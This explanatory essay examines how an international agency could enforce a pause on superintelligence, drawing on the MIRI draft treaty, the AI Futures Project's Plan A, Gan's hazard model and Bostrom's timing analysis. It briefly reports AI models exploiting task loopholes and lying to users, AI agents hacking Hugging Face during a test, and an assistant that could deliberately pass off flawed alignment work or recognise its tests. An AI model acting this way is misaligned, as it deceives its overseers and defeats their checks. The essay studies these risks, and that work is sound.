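# Designing an international agency to enforce a pause on superintelligence

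## What a pause agency would do, and what it would not know

A pause on superintelligence is a proposed agreement between states to stop making the most advanced AI systems more capable until researchers have learned how to make much stronger ones safe. Existing systems would keep running, and safety research would continue. The states do not trust each other, so the proposals include an agency to check whether everyone is keeping the agreement and organise a response if someone is not. This agency, which does not exist today, could be an international body or a joint arrangement between a few governments.

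Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies have made it their stated goal. The case for pausing before anyone does rests mainly on the problem of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a modern AI system with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well on its training tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can then set a goal by editing the weights by hand, or say with certainty how the system will act in situations unlike its training. It cites models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers'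 best efforts. Such faults are tolerable in a chatbot, but developers might not get a second chance to fix them in a system that could outplan people at everything.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. Developers use it to train new models, which at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, and to run finished ones, which engineers call inference. A pause would restrict training and leave most inference alone, but that works only while the trained models are fairly safe. Once somebody has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm just by running, or that can do AI research by itself, the agency would have to police everyday use as well. That is a large part of why Scher and colleagues want to stop early.

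Progress also comes from better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed has fallen about threefold a year. A single invention can bring a larger gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore allow more capable models every year unless someone also slowed the research.

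### Why one country cannot do it alone

Suppose the United States accepted all this and stopped its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about the rest of the world, they might gain a couple of years. (Catching up with the paused leader is not the same as reaching superintelligence, and nobody knows how far apart the two are.)

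The companies are in the same position as the countries. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. A competitor can believe that the race is dangerous and still see nothing to gain from being the only one to leave. The American government reasons this way in public. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An agency would have to change that reasoning by giving each side good grounds to believe that the other has stopped too.

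### Two designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. The agreement would hold AI capability roughly at its current level. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and allow large groups of chips only in monitored facilities. It would ban training runs above a set size, along with a narrow range of research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would stay legal. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort other states could disrupt their projects. The halt would last until, among other conditions, alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success and agreed on which methods work, which could take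 decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse some of the new powers.

*AI 2040* (July 2026), which most people call Plan A, is a year-by-year story from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that prevents superintelligence from arriving in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, explains that the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. AI companies keep training models under a ceiling on capability, which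 both countries raise at the same rate. They stop in 2035, when AI is at about the level of the best human minds. These systems then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres for five years, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the economy in the scenario as roughly doubling every year.

The pause is nearly the whole of MIRI's plan and a late stage of the plan from Kokotajlo's group. The two groups disagree most about whether AI can do the alignment research. Kokotajlo's group would let capability rise a long way before pausing, because billions of expert-level AI workers might then solve the problem quickly, and because it thinks guards and monitoring can contain systems of that level even if they are misaligned. Scher and colleagues call relying on such a scheme an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems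 strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use.

The record of treaties, however, counts against relying on a very long pause. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt of many decades would have to outlast both. That is a good reason to use the time quickly, but it gives no reason to think that a decade will be enough.

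People who want a harder stop have criticised Plan A. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader objected that limits on giant data centres will not save anyone if researchers keep publishing, since somebody may find an algorithm that reaches superhuman ability on modest hardware. The reply was that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. It does not forbid researchers to share ideas, though, and Kokotajlo's side of the exchange resisted such a ban partly because the public needs open discussion to judge whether an AI system is safe. Another participant asked what would happen if both governments knew of such an algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. This question is hard for both Plan A and a harder stop, and nobody in the exchange had a good answer.

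### Three unknowns

The agency would have no records of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk, as an insurer has records of house fires. Its members would be working under deep uncertainty, meaning that they could not agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. Published estimates vary widely. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The agency could not simply average these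 figures, because they rest on different views of how AI works and what would count as a solution.

For an agency the uncertainty comes down to three matters.

The agency would not know when AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that the field has no reliable way to predict them. Both groups treat AI's ability to automate AI research as a turning point, and when they wrote, median forecasts for its arrival ranged from 2028 to 2033. A training limit that is too low would deprive the world of useful technology, but if the limit is too high, the agency may discover the mistake only after the dangerous system exists.

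The agency also would not know how much a month of alignment research lowers the danger of later systems. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Plan A moves to superintelligence in 2040, but Astral Codex Ten says that the date serves the story's narrative flow, and that if the AI systems of the time asked for until 2100, they should get it. One reader of the plan suspected that we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Past progress is a poor guide to who is right, because the hardest problems may appear only in systems that nobody has built.

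The agency would still not know whether anyone was cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and it makes the worst-case assumption that a rival has hidden the rest and is training a military AI. Scher and colleagues worry about countries outside the agreement as well as secret state projects within it. Finding nothing would be some evidence that nobody was cheating, but its strength would depend on how likely the agency was to find a project that did exist.

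A small calculation shows how these combine. Suppose a country hides 1.5% of its chips. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a dangerous system would need a training run on the country's entire stock with the methods known when the pause begins. The hidden chips are then too weak by a factor of about 67. If the necessary compute keeps falling threefold a year, and the secret project has access to the same improvements, the project closes the gap in a little under four years. If limits on research slow the fall to 1.5-fold a year, it needs a little over ten. The AI Futures Project's estimate, from a much more detailed analysis, is more than a decade. If a dangerous system needs only a tenth of the compute assumed here, the project closes the gap in less than two years at the threefold rate.

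At the end of its first year, the agency might receive an ambiguous report of a large electricity load that matches no declared site. If alignment researchers are a year from a method that works, it may be best to investigate quietly and let them finish. If they are fifteen years away, a real secret project would finish before they do, so the agency has to find it and stop it. But the report may be wrong, and an accusation could break up the agreement and leave the researchers with no more time. The right response therefore depends on the state of alignment research and on where the danger lies, and the agency would be guessing at both. Scher and colleagues foresee a harsher form of this dilemma, in which leaders weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

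### The politics in December 2026

When MIRI published its draft, it said that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. Over the next year, the subject came much closer to reaching governments. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

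The UN General Assembly opened little more than a week after those calls. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, summarizes the week. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test run had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

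Three days after that speech, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China nevertheless agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not superintelligence in the sense above. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted the term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI". In November Bessent said the two governments would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that there was no commitment to slow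 development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarises their positions. The only AI result Bessent reported was an understanding that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how this would work. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington currently uses the supply of such chips to stay ahead, whereas Plan A would put it under joint control.

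Six AI and technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

No government or company has a binding obligation to pause. The talks resemble the opening stage of confidence-building and transparency that Scher and colleagues propose for countries not yet ready for a full agreement, but they set no limits and include no inspections. Politicians have connected AI with China, which one reader of Plan A had doubted they would do, and so far Washington has mostly concluded that it must compete harder. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business that AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

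## How extra time for alignment research lowers risk

People who want to slow AI down expect researchers to use the time to make later systems safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a slower pace so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Estimating how much safety an extra month adds requires a model. Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a fairly explicit one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in which a company divides a growing stock of compute among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer.

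The model covers a period of fast progress, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe at a given time, if one has not already happened.

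### The value of a month

Some of the hazard comes from keeping an AI system in use, since every month gives it another chance to do harm. This is state hazard. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability moves, however fast the company gets there. Safety research includes alignment research, testing, and the study of what happens inside a model. It builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that shrinks both kinds of hazard:

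hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, and adding another 0.69 halves it again. Gan assumes that knowledge keeps its value, so a method that researchers find today also reduces the danger of every stronger system that follows.

During a pause the company takes no steps, so step hazard stops. State hazard continues, because the existing systems are still running.

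If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75%, for example, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

Now suppose the company inserts one extra month before it goes on. In that month researchers gain some knowledge, m, which shrinks every later hazard by roughly the fraction m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, they save about m × A. Meanwhile the current system runs for another month, with hazard w. So:

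value of a month = m × A − w

In Gan's main scenario, the company initially faces a cumulative hazard of 1.386, equivalent to a 75% probability of catastrophe. A month of research adds 0.086 to S, which removes about 8.3% of every later hazard. The first system is weak, so running it for another month adds only about 0.002 to the hazard. The month therefore lowers cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, to about 1.27. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 72%, while a twelve-month pause reduces it to 40%.

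The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, which Gan took from a worked example in the group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Nobody has measured the productivity of the research either. The group also judged that outside risk assessments, with a government cap on risk, would lower the probability to about 40%. Gan treated that policy as equivalent to a year's pause and chose the value of m that gives 40%. The three percentage points a month therefore restate the group's opinion and are not evidence that a pause would work. The formula does let readers see which quantity a sceptic disputes.

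Many people would dispute the 75%. Gan notes that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. The table keeps Gan's value for research productivity and reduces all the hazards proportionally.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after a one-month pause | Risk after a twelve-month pause |
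|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72% | 40% |
| 25% | 23.2% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 1.9% |

For someone who starts from a 5% risk, the extra month lowers it by less than half a percentage point, and they could reasonably ask whether that justifies the delay.

The risk also depends on how the company uses its compute during the pause. The calculation above leaves safety research with its usual 5%. If the company moves its capability research compute to safety, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, and a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk to 15%. If it uses all its compute to serve customers instead, researchers learn at half the usual speed, mostly by watching systems already in use.

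The estimated benefit of a pause also depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge keeps its value. When Gan assumes that half of it stops being useful by the end of the period, the same pause lowers risk by 44 percentage points instead of 60. Some methods might lose all their value. For example, a test that catches lies in today's models may be useless against a system that recognises the test.

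Even an endless pause cannot bring the risk to zero, because existing systems can cause a catastrophe before researchers have learned enough to prevent it. With Gan's numbers, the remaining risk is about 2.7%. It is higher when the systems left running are more dangerous, which is one argument for starting the pause early.

### If the research achieves nothing

If research adds no knowledge, m is zero and the value of the month is −w, because the pause only exposes the world to the existing systems for longer. This matters little at the start of Gan's scenario, where a year-long pause that yields no knowledge adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and raises the risk from 75% to 75.7%. Just before the end of the period, however, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a company that paused then and learned nothing would face a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month.

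A month breaks even when research removes a fraction w/A of later hazard. At the start, that is only about 0.17% a month, roughly a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. So anyone who thinks an early pause would make a catastrophe more likely must either believe that safety research does almost nothing to reduce the hazard or have some other harm in mind, such as a secret project overtaking the countries that stopped.

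The calculation assumes that the company resumes where it left off and at the same pace. If its stock of chips has grown during the pause, it will move through the later stages faster and spend less time with dangerous systems in use. In Gan's scenario, an otherwise useless twelve-month pause at the start then lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. It would be unwise to rely on this result, because it assumes that rushing makes each step no more dangerous, and a company moving at that speed may well miss warning signs. Gan mentions the AI Futures Project's worry that chips left idle under an agreement could produce a very fast burst of progress when the agreement ends.

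### People who die while the world waits

Gan counts only the catastrophe, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished state risks from step risks, also counts deaths from other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. An aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

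His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

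Of course, a pause is not a decision never to build superintelligence, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. He assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year before a successful launch and 1 in 1,400 afterwards, and that safety research lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed percentage a year. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to:

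(death rate before − death rate after) / (death rate before + rate of safety progress)

If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, a continuous rate of about 0.105, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%. By this reckoning, waiting is better than launching only when the risk is above that level. The table gives the threshold for several rates of progress, along with Bostrom's optimal waiting times for three starting risks.

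| Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only when alignment research progresses at a moderate pace. Very fast research removes most of the danger within a year or two, so there is little reason to wait longer. When research is very slow, people die during the wait while the launch becomes hardly any safer, so a long delay isn't justified even if the risk is high.

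However, the advice to hurry when progress is slow depends heavily on how much people value years of life in the distant future. If they discount future years by 3% a year, the best wait with 1% progress rises from zero to 29 years if the initial risk is 50%, and from 14 to 76 years if it is 80%.

Bostrom's death rate is also too high for short delays. He assumes 2.5% of people die each year, whereas the 170,000 deaths a day are about 0.8% of the world's population a year. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die old, so far fewer of those alive today would die in the first years of a pause than he assumes. Correcting this would lengthen many of the waits in the table. Existing and specialised AI could still be used for medical research during a pause, and Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile.

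Combining his figures with Gan's lets us compare the lives a month's delay would save with the deaths during it. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, which Bostrom notes is far from certain even if a misaligned superintelligence takes over. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by three percentage points would then save about 250 million lives on average, against five million deaths during the month. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, but below about 0.06 points, the deaths during the month would outnumber the lives saved.

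Those deaths would fall more heavily on the old and the terminally ill. Someone who is 85 or terminally ill may have no later chance to benefit, whereas a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, would generally shorten the best delay.

### Whether only living people count

All these calculations include only people who already exist. One commenter on the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to the forum LessWrong compared this to advising somebody who wants to stay alive and does not mind killing others to do it. The commenter argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another reader complained that the calculation leaves out things that living people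 want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that continues after them.

Bostrom replied that this is not his all-things-considered view of ethics. He sees it as one part of a more complicated view and thinks it useful to work out the parts separately. He had set aside the interests of future generations for later work, and in 2003 he had argued that even very long delays can be best for them if they make extinction less likely. A third participant defended him by citing falling birth rates and saving habits as evidence that most people care far more about the living than about distant descendants. People may well behave that way, but this does not settle what an agency acting for everyone should do, and few people would be indifferent to extinction if they were sure of dying peacefully first.

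The results depend heavily on this. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters and, purely for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. With the same assumptions about AI, including safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to just under 1%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to almost 38.

### The case for decades

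MIRI has waits of that length in mind. Even under Bostrom's assumptions, someone who starts from a 99% risk and expects it to fall by 1% a year should wait 35 years. But they would then launch superintelligence at a 69% risk, which nobody at MIRI would accept.

MIRI argues that developers might get no second chance with the first system strong enough to overpower people. If methods that work on weaker systems may fail on that one, researchers need a theory that lets them predict when a method will carry over, and such theories have often taken generations to develop. In Gan's terms, m is small and knowledge transfers badly. If research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the fall from 75% to 40% would take about 15 years instead of one.

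Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty with no end date. Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, and notes their suggestion that genetically engineered people of exceptional intelligence could help the world reach it safely. Waiting for those people to grow up would by itself take a couple of decades.

There is a good argument that alignment could take decades, but it does not show that alignment will take that long. Nobody has measured the rate of progress needed to derive that figure, and the argument assumes that people will do most of the research.

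### Whether AI can do the research

How long people want to wait depends largely on how much of this work they would give to AI. According to Gan, Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing down could give it another year or two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with the help of the companies' plans to automate the research, which he calls "nebulous". He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, though his group's Plan A still relies on AI labour.

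A stronger AI assistant changes both sides of Gan's formula, since researchers learn more each month but the assistant is more dangerous to keep running. At the start of the scenario, an assistant that doubled the rate of learning would be worth using even if it were about fifty times as dangerous to run as the system it replaced, not counting the danger of building it. The argument for using AI is therefore strong if it can double the rate at which the risk falls, but it is harder to know whether it can.

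People can easily check some kinds of AI work, such as by running a program's tests or having a computer verify a formal proof. Alignment methods are harder to check because the final test is whether they work on a system more powerful than any that exists, and nobody can safely run that test. An AI assistant might produce work that convinces reviewers but is wrong, and a misaligned assistant might do so on purpose. People would then believe that S had risen when it had not, and might end the pause as a result.

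Supporters of automation reasonably answer that much of the work is easier to check than this. Researchers can hide a fault in a model and see whether an AI-built tool finds it, or have one AI search for errors in another's results. Bostrom also expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system and use its abilities. Automation seems likely to measurably speed up the parts of alignment research that have clear tests. The main disagreement is over whether those parts are enough, and publishing more papers per month would not resolve it.

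Gan's scenario includes no danger after AI reaches the level of top experts, because Gan assumes that such an AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. If it cannot, the total hazard ahead is greater than 1.386. Each month of research that carries over to those successors is then worth more than the formula gives, and the world needs many more such months.

### Delay on the calendar and time gained

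The calculations so far treat a month's pause as a month's delay to dangerous AI. A recent case shows that the two can differ enormously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

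Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can go on finding better algorithms in the meantime, and the run that begins in January will use them. With Gan's numbers, a true six-week halt at the start of the scenario would lower the risk by about four percentage points, while two or three days would lower it by about a quarter of a point. (Even that supposes that Anthropic's competitors wait as well.)

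The six weeks may still help in another way. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects that include alignment. More safety research gets done each month they stay there, which could easily matter more than the delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Although 14 days is shorter than six weeks, Lifland expects the wait to achieve more if the company keeps it up throughout the period of fast progress. The wait recurs with every new model and slows how quickly each one can help build the next. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates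 that the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a legal rule would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

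A complete halt to research can gain less time than it lasts if the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Suppose a company stops all capability research for a year at the start of the scenario and then returns to its usual division of compute. It would then have four times as many chips as when it stopped, and Gan's equations imply that it would reach the end of the period in month 23 instead of month 18. The year-long pause would therefore delay the most dangerous systems by only about five months. To gain the full year, an agency would have to limit the supply of chips during the pause or the share that companies use for capability research afterwards.

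## Choosing the start and length of a pause when research productivity is unknown

An agency has to write its rules before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Productivity could be several times higher than Gan assumes or close to zero, and a rule that works well at one value may fail badly at another.

### Three ways to end a pause

The simplest rule is a fixed term, in which the parties stop for, say, a year and resume on an agreed date whatever has happened. Companies can plan for the end, and nobody can prolong the pause to hold a rival back. However, the danger when they resume depends on how the research went during the pause.

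A second kind of rule makes the parties wait until they meet a condition, such as a risk below an agreed level. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes this form. It sets an acceptable level of risk but no end date, so the pause could last a few months or many decades.

The parties can also agree to a short term and decide at each review date whether to renew it. This lets them use what they have learned, but every review gives them a chance to leave.

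The table applies these rules to the start of Gan's scenario, with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed and the usual share of compute going to safety. Fast research is twice as productive as Gan assumes, and slow research is a quarter as productive. The last column adds, for illustration, a 10% chance that each yearly review ends the agreement early.

| Research | Risk with a fixed one-year pause | Wait until the risk of resuming is 10% | Chance that yearly renewals last that long |
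|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 17% | 1 year 3 months | 90% |
| As assumed | 40% | 2 years 6 months | 81% |
| Slow | 67% | 10 years | 39% |
| Fruitless | 76% | Never ends | None |

A fixed one-year pause is slightly too short if research is fast and far too short if it is slow. If research is fruitless, the pause barely changes the risk, but people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists this among the ways a pause can backfire.

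The conditional rule handles slow research much better, if the agreement survives for ten years. But if research is fruitless, the pause never ends. Bostrom worries about a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban, whereas somebody who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would say that the rule had worked. Plan A also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

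Even an endless pause is not safe, because the existing systems keep running. With Gan's numbers, 49 years of fruitless waiting would be as dangerous as going ahead at full speed.

Renewal is most useful when the first year's results are surprising. If researchers have learned nothing, the parties can fund different approaches, or tighten the controls and prepare for a long wait. The rule for handling disagreement at a review matters a lot. If the pause lapses unless everyone renews it, any one party can end it, whereas if it continues until everyone agrees to stop, any one party can prolong it forever.

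### Promising to limit both danger and delay

Governments may want guarantees that limit both risk and delay. The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly cap on the risk that each company may create, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep to such a cap without falling more than a year behind schedule.

Gan's scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. It also limits delay to twelve months at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake at any of them. The cap and the delay limit conflict when research is slow, since the company then needs more time to make each new system safe enough for the cap.

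If researchers had learned nothing, the last system in the scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe in its first month. To get from 2.82 to 0.0492, research must cut the hazard about 57-fold, which is 5.8 halvings.

Researchers need about eight months for each halving when they have the usual 5% of the company's compute. With all of it, they would have twenty times as much, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so they would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving would then take at least 2.9 months, and all the halvings together would take 17.2 months (before rounding).

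At full speed the whole period lasts 18 months, and the limit on delay allows 12 more. So:

lowest workable productivity = 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 of the assumed value

If the true productivity is below 0.57, no schedule makes it possible to keep both promises. Pausing at a different time or doing the research in a different order would not help, because the calculation already assumes that researchers learn at the fastest possible rate for all 30 months. Even a productivity of 0.57 does not guarantee success, because learning at that rate would take all of a company's compute and leave none to build the system.

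Gan's regulator governs one country and has a rival outside its control. An international agency would include the rival in the agreement, so its time limit would come from the danger that a secret project catches up. If that danger allowed ten years of delay instead of one, researchers would have 138 months, and the same division gives a minimum of about 0.12. Including the rival would therefore make the promise possible over a much wider range of productivities.

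A monthly cap on hazard can still allow a high total risk. A company that stayed exactly at this cap for 30 months would create a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. In one of Gan's simulations, research is a quarter as productive as assumed, and the company slows down just enough to obey the cap. This delays it by 52 months, yet its risk ends up 20 percentage points higher than at full speed because it spends years running dangerous systems at the permitted level. In the same circumstances, a fixed one-year pause devoted to safety research lowers the risk by about 20 points. An agency that adopts a monthly cap should therefore also limit the total hazard over the whole period.

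### Learn, then replay

Gan also describes a schedule that fulfills both promises when research productivity is only slightly above the minimum. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research, and its AI becomes no more capable. The company then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, reaching every level of capability exactly a year late.

The replay takes only a small share of the company's compute because compute keeps growing. Suppose the company starts with 100 units of compute and would normally put 50 into capability research. If compute doubles every six months, the company has 400 units a year later. It can then do the original amount of capability research with 50 units, an eighth of the total, and give the other 350 to safety. Researchers therefore learn almost as fast during the replay as they did during the year of waiting.

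Both promises hold under this schedule if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. This threshold is higher than 0.57 partly because some compute goes to capability research, but mainly because developing each stronger system adds a danger of its own. That danger doubles the hazard at the last step, so researchers must halve the hazard once more to cancel it. Nobody knows whether another schedule would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

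At 0.69, the schedule leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. If productivity equals the assumed value, the risk is 2%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years as a whole, but they would get nothing for the first 30 months. Governments and companies seem very unlikely to agree to that, and the schedule is incompatible with a pause that leaves existing systems running.

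If a regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the assumed value, it could choose a gentler option in which the company would learn for seven and a half months and then divide its compute between capability research (21%), safety research (40%) and customers (39%). Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years.

The difference between 13% and 4.1% roughly indicates the value of measuring research productivity. It slightly overstates the benefit because the two schedules are not equally safe. If productivity equals the assumed value, the 13% schedule leaves a 2% risk and the 4.1% schedule leaves an 8% risk. Better knowledge would let the agency choose between more safety and more services, instead of giving up services to maintain a large margin of error. A measurement would be worth still more to an agency that could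 not rule out a productivity of 0.5, since it might allow the agency to make a promise that would otherwise be impossible.

Research productivity is hard to measure. Researchers can count how many planted faults a new method finds, but they cannot observe how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. They would also need to know how well the method works on stronger systems. If half of all safety knowledge loses its value as capability rises, the schedule needs 1.07 times the assumed productivity instead of 0.69 times, so no one could keep both promises this way even if the assumed productivity were correct.

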